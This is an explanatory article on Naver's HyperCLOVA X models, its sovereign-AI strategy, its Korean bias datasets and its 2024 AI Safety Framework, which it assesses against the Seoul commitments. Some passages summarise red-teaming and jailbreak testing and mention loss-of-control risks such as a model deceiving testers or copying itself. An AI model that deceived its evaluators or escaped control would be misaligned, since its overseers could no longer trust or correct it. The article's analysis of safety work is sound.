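# Naver's HyperCLOVA X models and the Naver AI Safety Framework

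## HyperCLOVA, HyperCLOVA X and the case for sovereign AI, 2021 to 2024

In August 2023, the South Korean internet company Naver launched HyperCLOVA X, a family of large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It succeeded HyperCLOVA, which Naver built in 2021. The company sells these models as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or region develops and runs itself to fit its own language, culture and law. Naver has had a safety framework for them since June 2024.

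Naver runs South Korea's dominant search engine, and *The CEO leading ‘Korea’s Google’ in its battle against Big Tech* (Gordon, 2024) traces the company's nickname to its success in holding that market against Google. It has also built shopping, payments, maps, blogs, discussion groups and a question-and-answer site, which give it an enormous store of everyday Korean writing. Naver also had a search business to protect. At a business forum in July 2024, chief executive Choi Soo-yeon pointed out that a search engine shows several documents and lets the user choose, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer. In Naver's summary of the session, *CEO Choi Soo-yeon takes part in panel discussion*, Choi calls sovereign AI the company's answer to how it can compete with the global technology giants at all.

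### Tokens, training and the price of Korean

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text and has it predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the right tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, first on sample requests with good answers. People then compare answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

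Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until it has filled a vocabulary of fixed size. If the sample is mostly English, English words fill most of the vocabulary. Computers store a Korean syllable as three bytes, so a syllable without its own token can break into three tokens. Providers charge by the token, and a model can take in only so many tokens at once, so a Korean customer pays more for the same message and can fit less text into the model.

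In a lecture reported by Asia Economy (2023), Ha Jung-woo, then head of Naver's AI research centre, said that processing Korean cost 4.5 times as much as English. Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that builds the models, gave a matching figure in *HyperCLOVA X*, a post on the European Commission's discussion site, Futurium. It cited an experiment in which GPT-4 cost 347% more to process Korean than English. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) compares tokenizers on one set of Korean web documents. GPT-4's tokenizer needed 1,420 tokens for an average document, and HyperCLOVA X's needed 676. Google's Gemma, with a vocabulary two and a half times as large, needed 1,019, so foreign developers could reduce the penalty for Korean themselves.

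### HyperCLOVA

*What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim et al., 2021) presented HyperCLOVA as a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training text was 92.7% English and less than 0.02% Korean. HyperCLOVA used GPT-3's basic architecture and was trained in eight sizes, from 137 million to 82 billion parameters. Nearly half of its 561.8 billion training tokens came from blogs (273.6 billion), followed by online communities (83.3 billion), news (73.8 billion), comments (41.1 billion) and a question-and-answer site (27.3 billion). The English and Japanese Wikipedias supplied about 5 billion.

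This corpus is the basis for a claim that became broader as it was repeated. Asia Economy's *Naver AI Training Requires 'Korean Linguistics Knowledge'* claims that HyperCLOVA had learned from 6,500 times as much Korean as GPT-3, but rightly adds that the size of a dataset does not determine accuracy. Naver (2023) used the same figure to compare HyperCLOVA X with ChatGPT. Futurium later applied it to all of the training data, which cannot be right, because Kim and colleagues had set out to match the size of GPT-3's corpus.

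The tokenizer was the most distinctive part of the design. Korean attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, so "at school" is one written word, *hakgyo-eseo*, with two meaningful parts. Naver first split sentences at these boundaries with a program that analyses word structure, then applied byte-pair encoding. Kim and colleagues compared tokenizers on models of 1.3 billion parameters. On KorQuAD, a reading test, the new method produced the exact answer 55.3% of the time, against 51.3% for a standard byte-level tokenizer. On sorting headlines by topic, it scored 58.7 against 48.3. Translation from Korean into English was slightly worse.

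The 82-billion-parameter model did well on some tasks with only a few examples in its prompt. Shown 70 film reviews labelled positive or negative, it classified new ones correctly 88.2% of the time, close to the 89.7% of BERT, an older type of model trained specially for the task. It translated poorly into English, scoring 10.4 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a human translation, compared with 40.3 for a dedicated system. Kim and colleagues suspected this was because the training corpus contained little English. They were more interested in the model's uses for a company like Naver. Given five examples by an event designer, it wrote titles for shopping promotions that nine human judges preferred about as often as titles by human experts (33% to 31%, and the rest were ties).

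Their figures also allow an estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, which people often use as a rough proxy for capability. The usual rule is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. During prediction each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. For the largest model after 150 billion tokens:

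C ≈ 6 × (82 × 10⁹) × (150 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.4 × 10²² operations

This run took Naver 13.4 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 62 trillion operations per chip per second, which is plausible for that hardware. Naver later trained the model to 300 billion tokens, doubling the total to about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. D is the number of tokens used in training rather than the size of the corpus, because Naver trained on only a sample of the corpus.

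### HyperCLOVA X

On 24 August 2023 Naver unveiled HyperCLOVA X, along with a chatbot called CLOVA X and a search service called CUE: that was to follow in September. Baek (2023) reported that early users found the chatbot more accurate than its foreign rivals but weak on requests that called for creativity.

The technical report followed in April 2024. It covers two models, HCX-L and the lighter HCX-S, but does not give their parameter counts, so nobody outside the company can repeat the compute estimate for them. KED Global (2023) had reported 204 billion parameters at launch, a figure that came from Naver. The data mix had changed a great deal since 2021 and was now a third Korean, a third other languages (chiefly English), and a third code. Naver ran the first 90% of pretraining on passages of up to 4,096 tokens and the rest on passages of up to 32,768, so that the models could handle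 long documents.

Naver then fine-tuned the model on sample answers and applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. It trained a second model, the reward model, to score each answer so that the probability of people preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the score. It then trained the language model to write answers with a high score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started from. This training tended to make answers longer, so Naver's engineers used more human feedback and stopped the training early.

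The scores below are percentages from spring 2024, and every model in the table is now long out of date. HAE-RAE and Naver's own KoBigBench test Korean, and the other two benchmarks test English.

| Model | HAE-RAE | KoBigBench | BIG-Bench Hard | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCX-L | 84.1 | 78.7 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| HCX-S | 77.9 | 64.1 | 42.3 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 65.6 | 78.4 | 64.3 | 60.0 |
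| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 51.2 | 58.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| LLaMA 2 70B (Meta) | 57.8 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| EEVE 10.8B (Korean, on a foreign base) | 73.3 | 63.7 | 50.5 | 50.0 |

Naver concluded that HCX-L was on a par with GPT-4 for someone who uses both Korean and English. Their averages are level (67.4 to 67.1), but only because HCX-L's large lead in Korean cancels a large deficit in English. The Korean lead comes almost entirely from one test, HAE-RAE, and only from parts of it. HCX-L was far ahead on loan words (82 to 38), standard terminology (87 to 44), rare words and Korean history, but level with GPT-4 on reading comprehension and general knowledge. So it knew Korean vocabulary and facts that GPT-4 did not, but there is little sign that it reasoned better in Korean. The emphasis on Korean also hurt its score on TriviaQA, a quiz drawn from English-language sources, where it got 63.6 to LLaMA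 2's 75.6. Translation, the weak spot of 2021, had become a strength, and HCX-L beat both GPT-4 and Google's translation service from English into Korean.

### Why a country should have its own model

Naver's case for sovereign AI began with culture. Ha told Yoo (2024), in *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*, that AI is "basically a projection of certain values", and that those values come from wherever the data does. The company's favourite example was ChatGPT's response to a question about the time King Sejong, a fifteenth-century king, threw a MacBook. ChatGPT made up a story instead of rejecting the question. Naver's *Sovereign AI, a crucial challenge of the AI era* (2024) goes further, warning that models trained overwhelmingly on American data would gradually erode other cultures if they dominated the world market.

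The other half of the argument concerned dependence on foreign suppliers. In his 2023 lecture, Ha recalled that Google had raised its charges to app makers once it controlled the app market, and he expected foreign AI suppliers to become less accommodating too once they had won their market. Dependence also affects control of data. Naver offers to install its cloud at a customer's own site so that a government or bank can keep sensitive material where local law requires it.

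Naver defines sovereignty by whether the models a country uses reflect local norms and sustain the local economy, not by whether the country can build AI with local technology. This looser definition suits Naver, which hopes to sell such models abroad. But a government that buys from Naver to stop depending on Californian companies then depends on Naver, so the argument from dependence should also count against that purchase, though perhaps less heavily.

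Critics objected mainly to the economics. Kim Jin-hyung, a professor emeritus at the Korean science university KAIST, called the cost of such models "astronomical" in Daum's *Lack of Korean model to combat global AI raises industry concerns*, and doubted that anyone could easily match the big companies' economies of scale. Private investors put $1.39 billion into Korean AI in 2023 and $67.22 billion into American AI, according to Stanford figures that Asia Economy cited. At the forum where Ha spoke, Kim Young-jun of SK Telecom, a Naver rival, argued that the Korean market was too small to repay investment in expensive technology, and that the state should help companies expand overseas instead of guarding Korean data.

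Naver hardly disputed the gap. Sung Nako, who led its work on large models, expected it to widen, and said in Daum's *Naver aims to advance CLOVA X into multimodal AI* that survival would require better performance at lower running cost. The company also argued that a model for one language and culture needs less data and fewer chips than one for the whole world, and it looked abroad for the customers that Korea could not supply. Ha wanted public money, and warned in August 2024 that other governments were spending billions while Korea hesitated. That request drew an objection from Kim Myung-joo, president of the International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, who thought the strategy right for a company of Naver's size but was uneasy that Naver, rather than the government, was raising it. In Asia Economy's *Niche Strategy Is the Solution to Capital Disadvantage*, Kim warned that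 if Naver alone survived, Korea would have a domestic monopoly, and proposed that the state back a consortium.

The most important objection to the models themselves was that foreign ones would soon be as good in Korean. By the spring of 2024, a fair amount of evidence supported it. OpenAI's score on Naver's own KoBigBench had risen from 58 to 78 in a single generation, level with HCX-L. EEVE, which Korean developers had adapted from a French company's open model and which was probably a fraction of HCX-L's size, came within a point or two of HCX-S on KoBigBench and beat it in English. Naver was also losing search users despite its AI features. Asia Economy's *To Search AI, Text Input Required... Naver's Accessibility Lower than Big Tech* reported that its share of the Korean market fell from 62% to 55% between January and August 2024. But the objection applies only to the half of Naver's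 case that rests on performance. A country that worries about who sets the price, holds the data and can switch off the service has just as much reason to worry when the foreign model is excellent, and arguably more.

### Safety tests for Korean

If stereotypes and taboos differ between countries, American safety tests will miss some of what matters in Korea. Naver's researchers and their university partners published three datasets in 2023 to fill that gap. These datasets are probably the most useful thing the company has given other developers.

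*KoSBi* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) addresses social bias. The researchers used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the rules of Korea's human rights commission to list 72 demographic groups in 15 categories, including marital status and region of origin within Korea. They had HyperCLOVA write a context sentence about a group and a sentence to follow it, and 200 crowd workers labelled each sentence safe or unsafe, with three workers per item. They trained a classifier on the resulting 34,214 pairs, then had two sizes of HyperCLOVA and GPT-3 each write several continuations and kept the one the classifier rated safest. In human evaluation, this reduced biased output by an average of 16.5 percentage points across the models. The labels are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests, because the workers' agreement on whether a sentence was safe was only 0.26, on a scale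 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

In *SQuARe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) address a different problem, sensitive questions from well-meaning users. They collected 18,566 Korean headlines and petition titles and had HyperCLOVA turn them into three kinds of questions: divisive ones, ones with a clear ethical answer, and requests to predict the future, such as whether to buy Samsung shares. HyperCLOVA then wrote good and bad replies, and crowd workers sorted them. The dataset has 49,000 questions, 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones. An acceptable answer must be harmless without dodging the question, so a flat refusal does not count. Using the data to filter replies raised the proportion of acceptable ones by about 25% for HyperCLOVA and 16% for GPT-3.

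In *KoBBQ*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) adapted an American test of bias in question answering for Korea. They removed items that made no sense there, such as a stereotype about gun owners, changed the target group in others, and wrote new ones on regional origin, family structure, politics and education. For each stereotype, they asked 100 South Koreans whether it existed. The 268 templates that remained cover 12 categories and generate 76,048 questions. A typical item describes two people and asks which one fits the stereotype. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score for this version is the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it. A model that guesses at random scores zero for bias but badly for accuracy, so the two scores have to be read together.

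In that first trial, CLOVA X answered 86% of the ambiguous questions correctly, with a bias score of 0.058, well ahead of GPT-3.5 (62% and 0.165) and Anthropic's Claude 2 (55% and 0.156). GPT-4 did best, with 96.5% and 0.026, even though it is an American model and the test was written for Korea. When the text did contain the answer, CLOVA X did worse than all three.

Naver based its safety training on five AI principles it adopted in 2021: human-centred development, respect for diversity, explainability balanced with convenience, safety in the design of services, and privacy. For HyperCLOVA X, it turned these into a list of things the model must not produce, including hate, stereotypes, advice on crime, political opinions, private information, and any pretence of being human. The list covers what the model writes, and Naver's published policy did not address risks such as biochemical weapons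 or AI beyond human control until the framework of June 2024. To train the model to avoid the listed outputs, staff sent adversarial prompts to several versions of it at once, scored the replies, wrote a better one if none was perfect, and continued the conversation from the worst reply for up to seven turns.

The headline result in the technical report is a harmlessness score of 67.3 for HCX-L against 60.5 for the largest LLaMA 2, which Asia Economy's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reported as a safety ranking. The ranking is weak because the score multiplies truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of English questions about popular misconceptions, by one minus the toxicity of some generated text, and toxicity was so low for every model that truthfulness decides nearly everything. The KoBBQ results are less encouraging. HCX-L answered 74% of the ambiguous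 questions correctly, with a bias score of 0.197. Both results were worse than CLOVA X's the year before, though the samples differed and the finished chatbot may have had filters that the bare model lacked. This comparison omitted GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2023 trial, but a human test included it. HCX-L, the more capable of the two HyperCLOVA X models, was less safe than HCX-S both in that test and against a further set of 305 attacks translated from an Anthropic collection. In the human test, Naver's attackers rated the safety of replies from 0 to 7, and GPT-4 scored 4.23, HCX-S 4.21 and HCX-L 3.82. The translated attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against HCX-S and 7.4% against HCX-L.

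On 11 April 2024, the science ministry hosted Korea's first public red-teaming event, with Naver as principal partner. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. About 700 members of the public, by Asia Economy's count, tested four Korean models, from Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru, for seven kinds of failure, including false information, discrimination, malicious code and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. They held some 20,000 conversations. Naver's *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge 2024* (2024) reports that false information accounted for 42% of the attacks, followed by bias. Naver gave no breakdown by model, so the results don't show how its chatbot compared with the other three.

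## The Seoul commitments and Naver's 2024 safety framework

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, less than six weeks after the red-teaming event. On the first day, the two governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary pledges by AI companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese company Zhipu and two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics.

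### What a signatory promises

AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A signatory agrees to assess the severe risks of its models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds, the levels at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. A threshold for biological weapons might be that a model gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. Companies can define thresholds by capability, estimated risk or in other ways, but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies should also explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

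The company must then say how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting the weights (learned parameters) of unreleased models. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The company must also set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If nothing brings the risk back down, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The other commitments are to assign responsibility inside the company, report publicly on how it carries out the pledges, and explain how outsiders help check them. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

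Each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments provide for no inspector or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who won the Turing Award, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement but thought regulation would have to accompany them.

The commitments also cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. In a post of 19 August, *NAVER's approach to AI safety*, Naver (2024) called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model", and it seems fair to hold the company to that description. It is not obvious that the models met the definition, since HCX-L, the larger HyperCLOVA X model, was well behind GPT-4 on English reasoning tests in spring 2024. A strict reader could therefore conclude that Naver had promised nothing about the models it was selling.

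### Lee Hae-jin's argument for many models

Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, spoke at the summit's leaders' session. According to The Korea Times' *Naver founder calls for different AI models to reflect cultural diversity* (2024), he was worried that a handful of AI models would narrow how future generations see history and culture. He began by contrasting search results with a chatbot's single answer, a comparison Choi would repeat in July, and thought the difference mattered most for children. In Naver's account of the speech, he quoted George Orwell's line in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* about controlling the past and the future. If a few AIs dominated the present, he argued, people would know the past only through their answers. He said regions therefore needed their own models, and Naver would help countries build them. In its summary, Naver called such diversity a fundamental aspect of AI safety.

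This idea of safety is much broader than the one in the commitments Naver joined the same day, which address severe risks. It has some force as an argument about culture, though children in a country with one dominant national model would still get a single answer, just from a domestic model. It is weaker as an argument about weapons or loss of control, because a recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in any culture and someone has to secure each additional capable model. The best case for Lee's view is probably linguistic, because safeguards trained mainly on English could miss a dangerous request in Korean, and a Korean developer is well placed to notice.

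The next day Naver also joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Eight companies signed both the pledge and the commitments, so the two are easy to confuse. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) names 14 original signatories of the pledge, including four Korean companies that had not joined the commitments: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. The pledge is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI ("The World and Japan" Database, *Seoul AI Business Pledge*, 2024). The companies promise to keep investing in advanced models, work with small firms, train people and develop ways to label AI-generated content. They also promise internal risk management and mention the commitments approvingly, but the pledge sets no thresholds and doesn't commit them to holding back a dangerous model.

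### Loss of control: a review every three months

Naver published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, 27 days after the commitments and well before the deadline. The account below follows the English web text, which Naver (2024) dated 7 August. A PDF now on Naver's site is dated June 2024, but Naver must have edited it later, because it lists an AI Safety Center as its manager and ends with a section on future plans, neither of which is in the August text.

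The framework deals with two risks and has a separate procedure for each. Loss-of-control risk means AI systems causing the "severe disempowerment of the human species", which Naver distinguishes from the effects of present-day automation. To watch for it, Naver sorts AI into three technology levels:

| Level | Naver's description | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-scale AI | Hyper-scale AI systems | None |
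| Frontier AI | The highest capabilities that exist now or will within a few years | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold |
| Future AI | Systems that do not exist yet | Naver will decide later |

Models at the hyper-scale AI level are not subject to reviews, but the description of that level only repeats its name. In the August post, Naver called HyperCLOVA X both a frontier model and the world's third hyper-scale generative model in the same sentence. Naver presumably meant the quarterly reviews to apply to the model, but it doesn't say outright in either document which models are subject to them.

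A sixfold rise in performance is also hard to define. HCX-L scored 53.5 out of 100 on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test, so no successor can score six times as high. Naver suggests using training compute instead, on the grounds that larger systems usually perform better. By the rule used earlier for HyperCLOVA, C ≈ 6ND, a model with about 2.45 times the parameters and 2.45 times the training tokens takes six times the compute. HyperCLOVA took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, so a successor would have reached the trigger at about 9 × 10²³, but outsiders cannot do the same calculation for HyperCLOVA X.

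With steady growth, the sixfold trigger would hardly ever matter. It comes before the regular review only if compute grows more than sixfold within three months, and four such quarters in a row multiply it by

6⁴ = 1,296

in a year. At more ordinary rates the trigger comes late. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a sixfold rise takes ln 6 / ln g years. At fourfold growth a year that is about 15 months, by which time Naver would have held five regular reviews. Even at tenfold growth it is about nine months, or three reviews.

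However, a developer's compute grows in jumps, when it trains a large new model. If Naver finished a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor two weeks after a review, the trigger would usefully bring the next review forward by more than two months. But Naver does not specify the baseline, which could be the last model it reviewed, the last it released or the largest it has trained.

Compute also doesn't measure improvements that come from better methods. If Naver's researchers made training six times as efficient and used the same compute as before, the new model would be about as capable as one trained the old way with six times the compute, but the indicator would not change. Cleaner data and better fine-tuning have the same effect on a smaller scale. The quarterly review could still identify such a model if the reviewers look at what it can do.

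Naver promises to "look for signs of alarm" but names no dangerous capability, such as a model deceiving testers or copying itself to other computers, and no test or result that would count as a warning. It also does not say what happens if a review goes badly.

In English, Naver describes the reviews as a way to see whether loss-of-control risk is "positively correlated" with progress in AI. In the Korean PDF, also a later-edited copy, Naver says this risk does not rise steadily with performance, though some people think it could appear once systems become advanced enough. If that is right, a sixfold rise in compute is a poor warning sign, because the danger could appear after a small improvement or not appear after a very large one. Reviews on a fixed schedule are better suited to that kind of risk, but only if the reviewers know what to look for.

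### Misuse: a two-by-two matrix

The framework is more definite about misuse risk, the risk that people use an AI system to make biochemical weapons or otherwise turn it against its intended purpose. Naver's staff ask whether the system is for general use or for a special, sensitive field, and how much it needs guardrails, meaning technical or policy measures that restrict what it does or who can use it. The two answers give four outcomes:

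| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until further measures reduce the risk |
| **Special purpose** | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

For example, a model that proposes new compounds for a pharmaceutical laboratory is a special-purpose system because biochemistry is a sensitive field. If Naver's teams judge the need for guardrails to be low, only qualified chemists can use it. If they find that it designs toxins as easily as medicines, the need is high and Naver does not deploy it.

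A general chatbot is in the top row of the matrix. If the teams find little to worry about, Naver releases it and monitors how people use it. If testers get it to explain how to make a nerve agent, Naver has to withhold it until retraining or filters have reduced the risk enough. Naver also bars general-purpose systems from displaying special-use capabilities, so the chatbot should not be able to do the laboratory model's job. This rule is important because the matrix sorts systems by the developer's intended use, and other people may misuse capabilities the developer never meant them to use.

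Here Naver does say what will happen, and it may decide not to release the system. The outcome depends on whether the need for guardrails is low or high, but the framework does not define the line between them. Teams from across the company are to estimate how likely the risks are, with no figure or example to show what likelihood is too high, so two careful people could classify the same chatbot differently.

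Naver's documents are also inconsistent about the bottom row. The English text gives "biochemical weaponization" as its example of a special use. Under the rule on authorised users, that would mean Naver licenses a weapons tool. This is almost certainly a mistranslation, since the Korean text refers to the development of biochemical substances, as does Naver's launch announcement of 17 June, in effect. However, the announcement also says that Naver will withhold any system that needs extensive safety measures, whatever its purpose, until it has reduced the risks. That is weaker than the matrix's "do not deploy", because Naver could still release the toxin-designing model once it had reduced the risks.

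As evidence of its guardrails, Naver cites KoSBi, SQuARe and KoBBQ, its Korean datasets on bias and sensitive questions. In the August post, Naver also says that a red team regularly tests HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, biased information, factual errors and copyright infringement. It says it plans to label election-related AI content and join C2PA, an industry coalition that develops standards for tracing the origin of digital content. Naver later reported that it had become the first Korean member. This work is useful, and some of it answers the request in the Seoul commitments for ways to identify AI-generated content. But it deals with everyday chatbot failings and doesn't show whether HyperCLOVA X could help someone make a weapon.

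### From the Future AI Center to the board

A concern about a model passes through three bodies. The Future AI Center brings together staff from different departments to discuss risks. A risk management working group then decides which of these go to the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.

The centre has two jobs that can conflict. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* reported that Naver set it up on 1 January 2024 both to advance its AI technology and to make it safer. It had about 100 staff under Ha Jung-woo, the company's leading advocate of sovereign AI. The staff who would first have to raise a problem work for an organisation that is also responsible for making the technology succeed. The arrangement does have advantages, because the people looking for the models' dangers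 are those who know them best, and they have a direct line to the chief executive.

The board committee is better placed to be sceptical. According to Naver's *Integrated Report 2025* (2026), all three of its members in March 2026 were independent directors, who do not run the business. But the committee depends on the working group to raise issues with it, and the framework gives no criteria for when the group must do so. The framework also sets no deadline for a decision and does not specify whether training or deployment stops in the meantime.

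### The framework against the commitments

The table compares the August 2024 text with what Naver had agreed to in May. The Roman numerals are those of the commitments.

| Commitment | What the framework contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework before the summit in France | Published 17 June 2024 | Met |
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Quarterly reviews and the misuse matrix, but no named tests for severe risks | Partly met |
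| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No measurable limit for either risk; the sixfold rise only triggers a review | Missing |
| III. Explain how mitigations will keep risks within limits | Access limits and guardrails for misuse; nothing for loss of control or the security of weights | Partly met |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold, including a halt | Withholding a system for misuse; no stated response to a bad loss-of-control review, and no halt to development | Partly met for misuse, missing for loss of control |
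| V. Keep improving the methods | A general promise to update | Vague |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Three bodies with separate roles; no resources | Mostly met |
| VII. Report publicly on implementation | General descriptions of safety work, no review results | Vague |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | University partners, user feedback and public red teaming; no outside check on whether Naver follows the framework | Partly met |

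The missing thresholds are the most serious gap, because several other commitments depend on them. Unless a company says how much risk is too much, it cannot show that its mitigations keep a model below that limit, and it never has to admit that a model has crossed it. Naver's strongest outcome is "do not deploy", but the Seoul commitments also include being ready to stop developing a model. This gap matters too, because a model that could escape human control might do so during testing, before release, and thieves can steal weights that a company never meant to publish.

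Naver's models in mid-2024 were probably too weak to pose either of the framework's two risks on a serious scale, and a short document written within a month could reasonably leave details for later. But Naver could have set thresholds far above anything HyperCLOVA X could do without losing anything, and they would have been in place when its models improved.

Naver published the framework in June 2024, so on the three-month schedule, eight reviews of frontier AI should have been due by June 2026. No results from these reviews are known to have been published. Choi's letter in the *Integrated Report 2025* says that Naver keeps developing the framework, but gives no findings. The Seoul commitments let a company withhold information that would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial secrets, but this exception seems unlikely to cover whether a review took place, which model it examined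 and whether it found anything.

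## Newer models and the dispute over a Chinese component, 2025 to 2026

The HyperCLOVA X of 2024 worked mainly with text and answered in one go. From 2025, as those reviews were falling due, Naver trained models to work through a problem before answering, and then to take in images and sound. It also began releasing some of them, under the name SEED, as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

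### THINK, a model that reasons

SEED 0.5B, an early SEED model, has only half a billion parameters. Naver made it by pruning a larger model (removing the parameters that matter least) and by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Naver Cloud's paper *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) puts the model's training cost at about one thirty-ninth that of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. That figure probably leaves out the cost of training the larger model.

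THINK, which Naver introduced in June 2025, was the first HyperCLOVA X model built for reasoning. It can write out intermediate steps before its answer, or skip them when the user wants a quick reply. Naver trained it on 6 trillion tokens, mostly Korean and English. In a sample of the raw data, the filters kept only 1.4% of documents but almost 20% of blog posts, so Naver's old advantage in blogs was still of some use. A further trillion tokens focused on fields such as Korean medicine, economics and history. Naver then raised the amount of text the model can take in at once to 128,000 tokens, four times the limit of the 2024 models.

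The model learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so Naver dropped such problems as training went on.

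Naver compared THINK with Alibaba's Qwen3 and QwQ and with EXAONE Deep, from the Korean company LG. THINK came first on eight of nine Korean tests. Its lead was again widest on HAE-RAE, the test of Korean vocabulary and culture, where it scored 87.8 and the best rival scored 76.2. QwQ was slightly ahead on the ninth test, which used questions from the national college entrance exam (84.7 to 83.2). Naver did not disclose THINK's size, so nobody can check that the rivals were "similarly sized". In its own test runs, Naver also cut off all reasoning at 4,096 tokens, which could hurt models designed to think at greater length.

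A version of THINK that could read images correctly answered 46.4% of 206 maths and science questions from the entrance exam, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 50.9% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With reasoning switched off, its score fell to 21.7%. This version of THINK processed images with SigLIP-2, a component from Google.

### SEED 32B Think and SEED 8B Omni

In December 2025 Naver released two larger open-weight models. Some English articles call the first, HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, "32B Sync", because Korean spells "think" and "sync" the same way. Naver Cloud's paper *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a 72-layer language model and a vision encoder, which divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a list of numbers for each region. An adapter converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, so the model can process a question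 and a photograph as one sequence.

The first of four pretraining stages used 6 trillion tokens. By the rule used earlier, C ≈ 6ND, that stage alone took about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

nearly eight times the total for HyperCLOVA in 2021. If HyperCLOVA is the baseline, this is past the 2024 framework's sixfold trigger for a review.

These are Naver's own measurements. EXAONE handles only text, and the last row tests a model acting as a shop's customer-service agent.

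| Test | 32B Think | EXAONE 4.0 32B | Qwen3-VL 32B | InternVL3.5 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU (Korean professional exams) | 71.3 | 75.2 | 47.4 (72.1) | 61.2 |
| KoBALT (Korean grammar and meaning) | 50.6 | 48.3 | 21.1 (39.1) | 31.9 |
| HAE-RAE (Korean culture) | 87.4 | 64.3 | 51.5 (72.9) | 43.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects, English) | 87.7 | 89.9 | 71.5 (89.5) | 76.7 |
| KoNET (Korean school exams, with images) | 75.1 | – | 74.3 | 33.9 |
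| Tau² Retail (agent) | 71.6 | 59.5 | 57.0 | – |

Naver counted an answer as wrong if its software could not find it in the model's output. The most likely explanation for the gap between Qwen's first scores and its second, in brackets, is that Qwen often answered in a form the software missed. On the higher scores, Qwen matches or beats Naver's model in academic knowledge, and Naver's model clearly leads only on Korean language and culture. The results were similar in 2024. Naver's engineers also wrote that LG's model beat theirs on only one Korean test, KoBALT, but by their own figures the test was KMMLU.

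The main advance was in the agent scores. In the Tau² tests, another AI model plays the customer. With GPT-4.1 in that role, 32B Think came fairly close to GPT-5.1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scoring 58 against 64 on airline tasks and 71.6 against 78.1 on retail tasks. On telecom tasks it scored 65.1 with GPT-4.1 as the customer and 92.3 with GPT-5.1, so much of the result depends on which model plays the customer. 32B Think also passed the cut-off for the top 4% of candidates in the 2026 college entrance maths exam when Naver took its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem.

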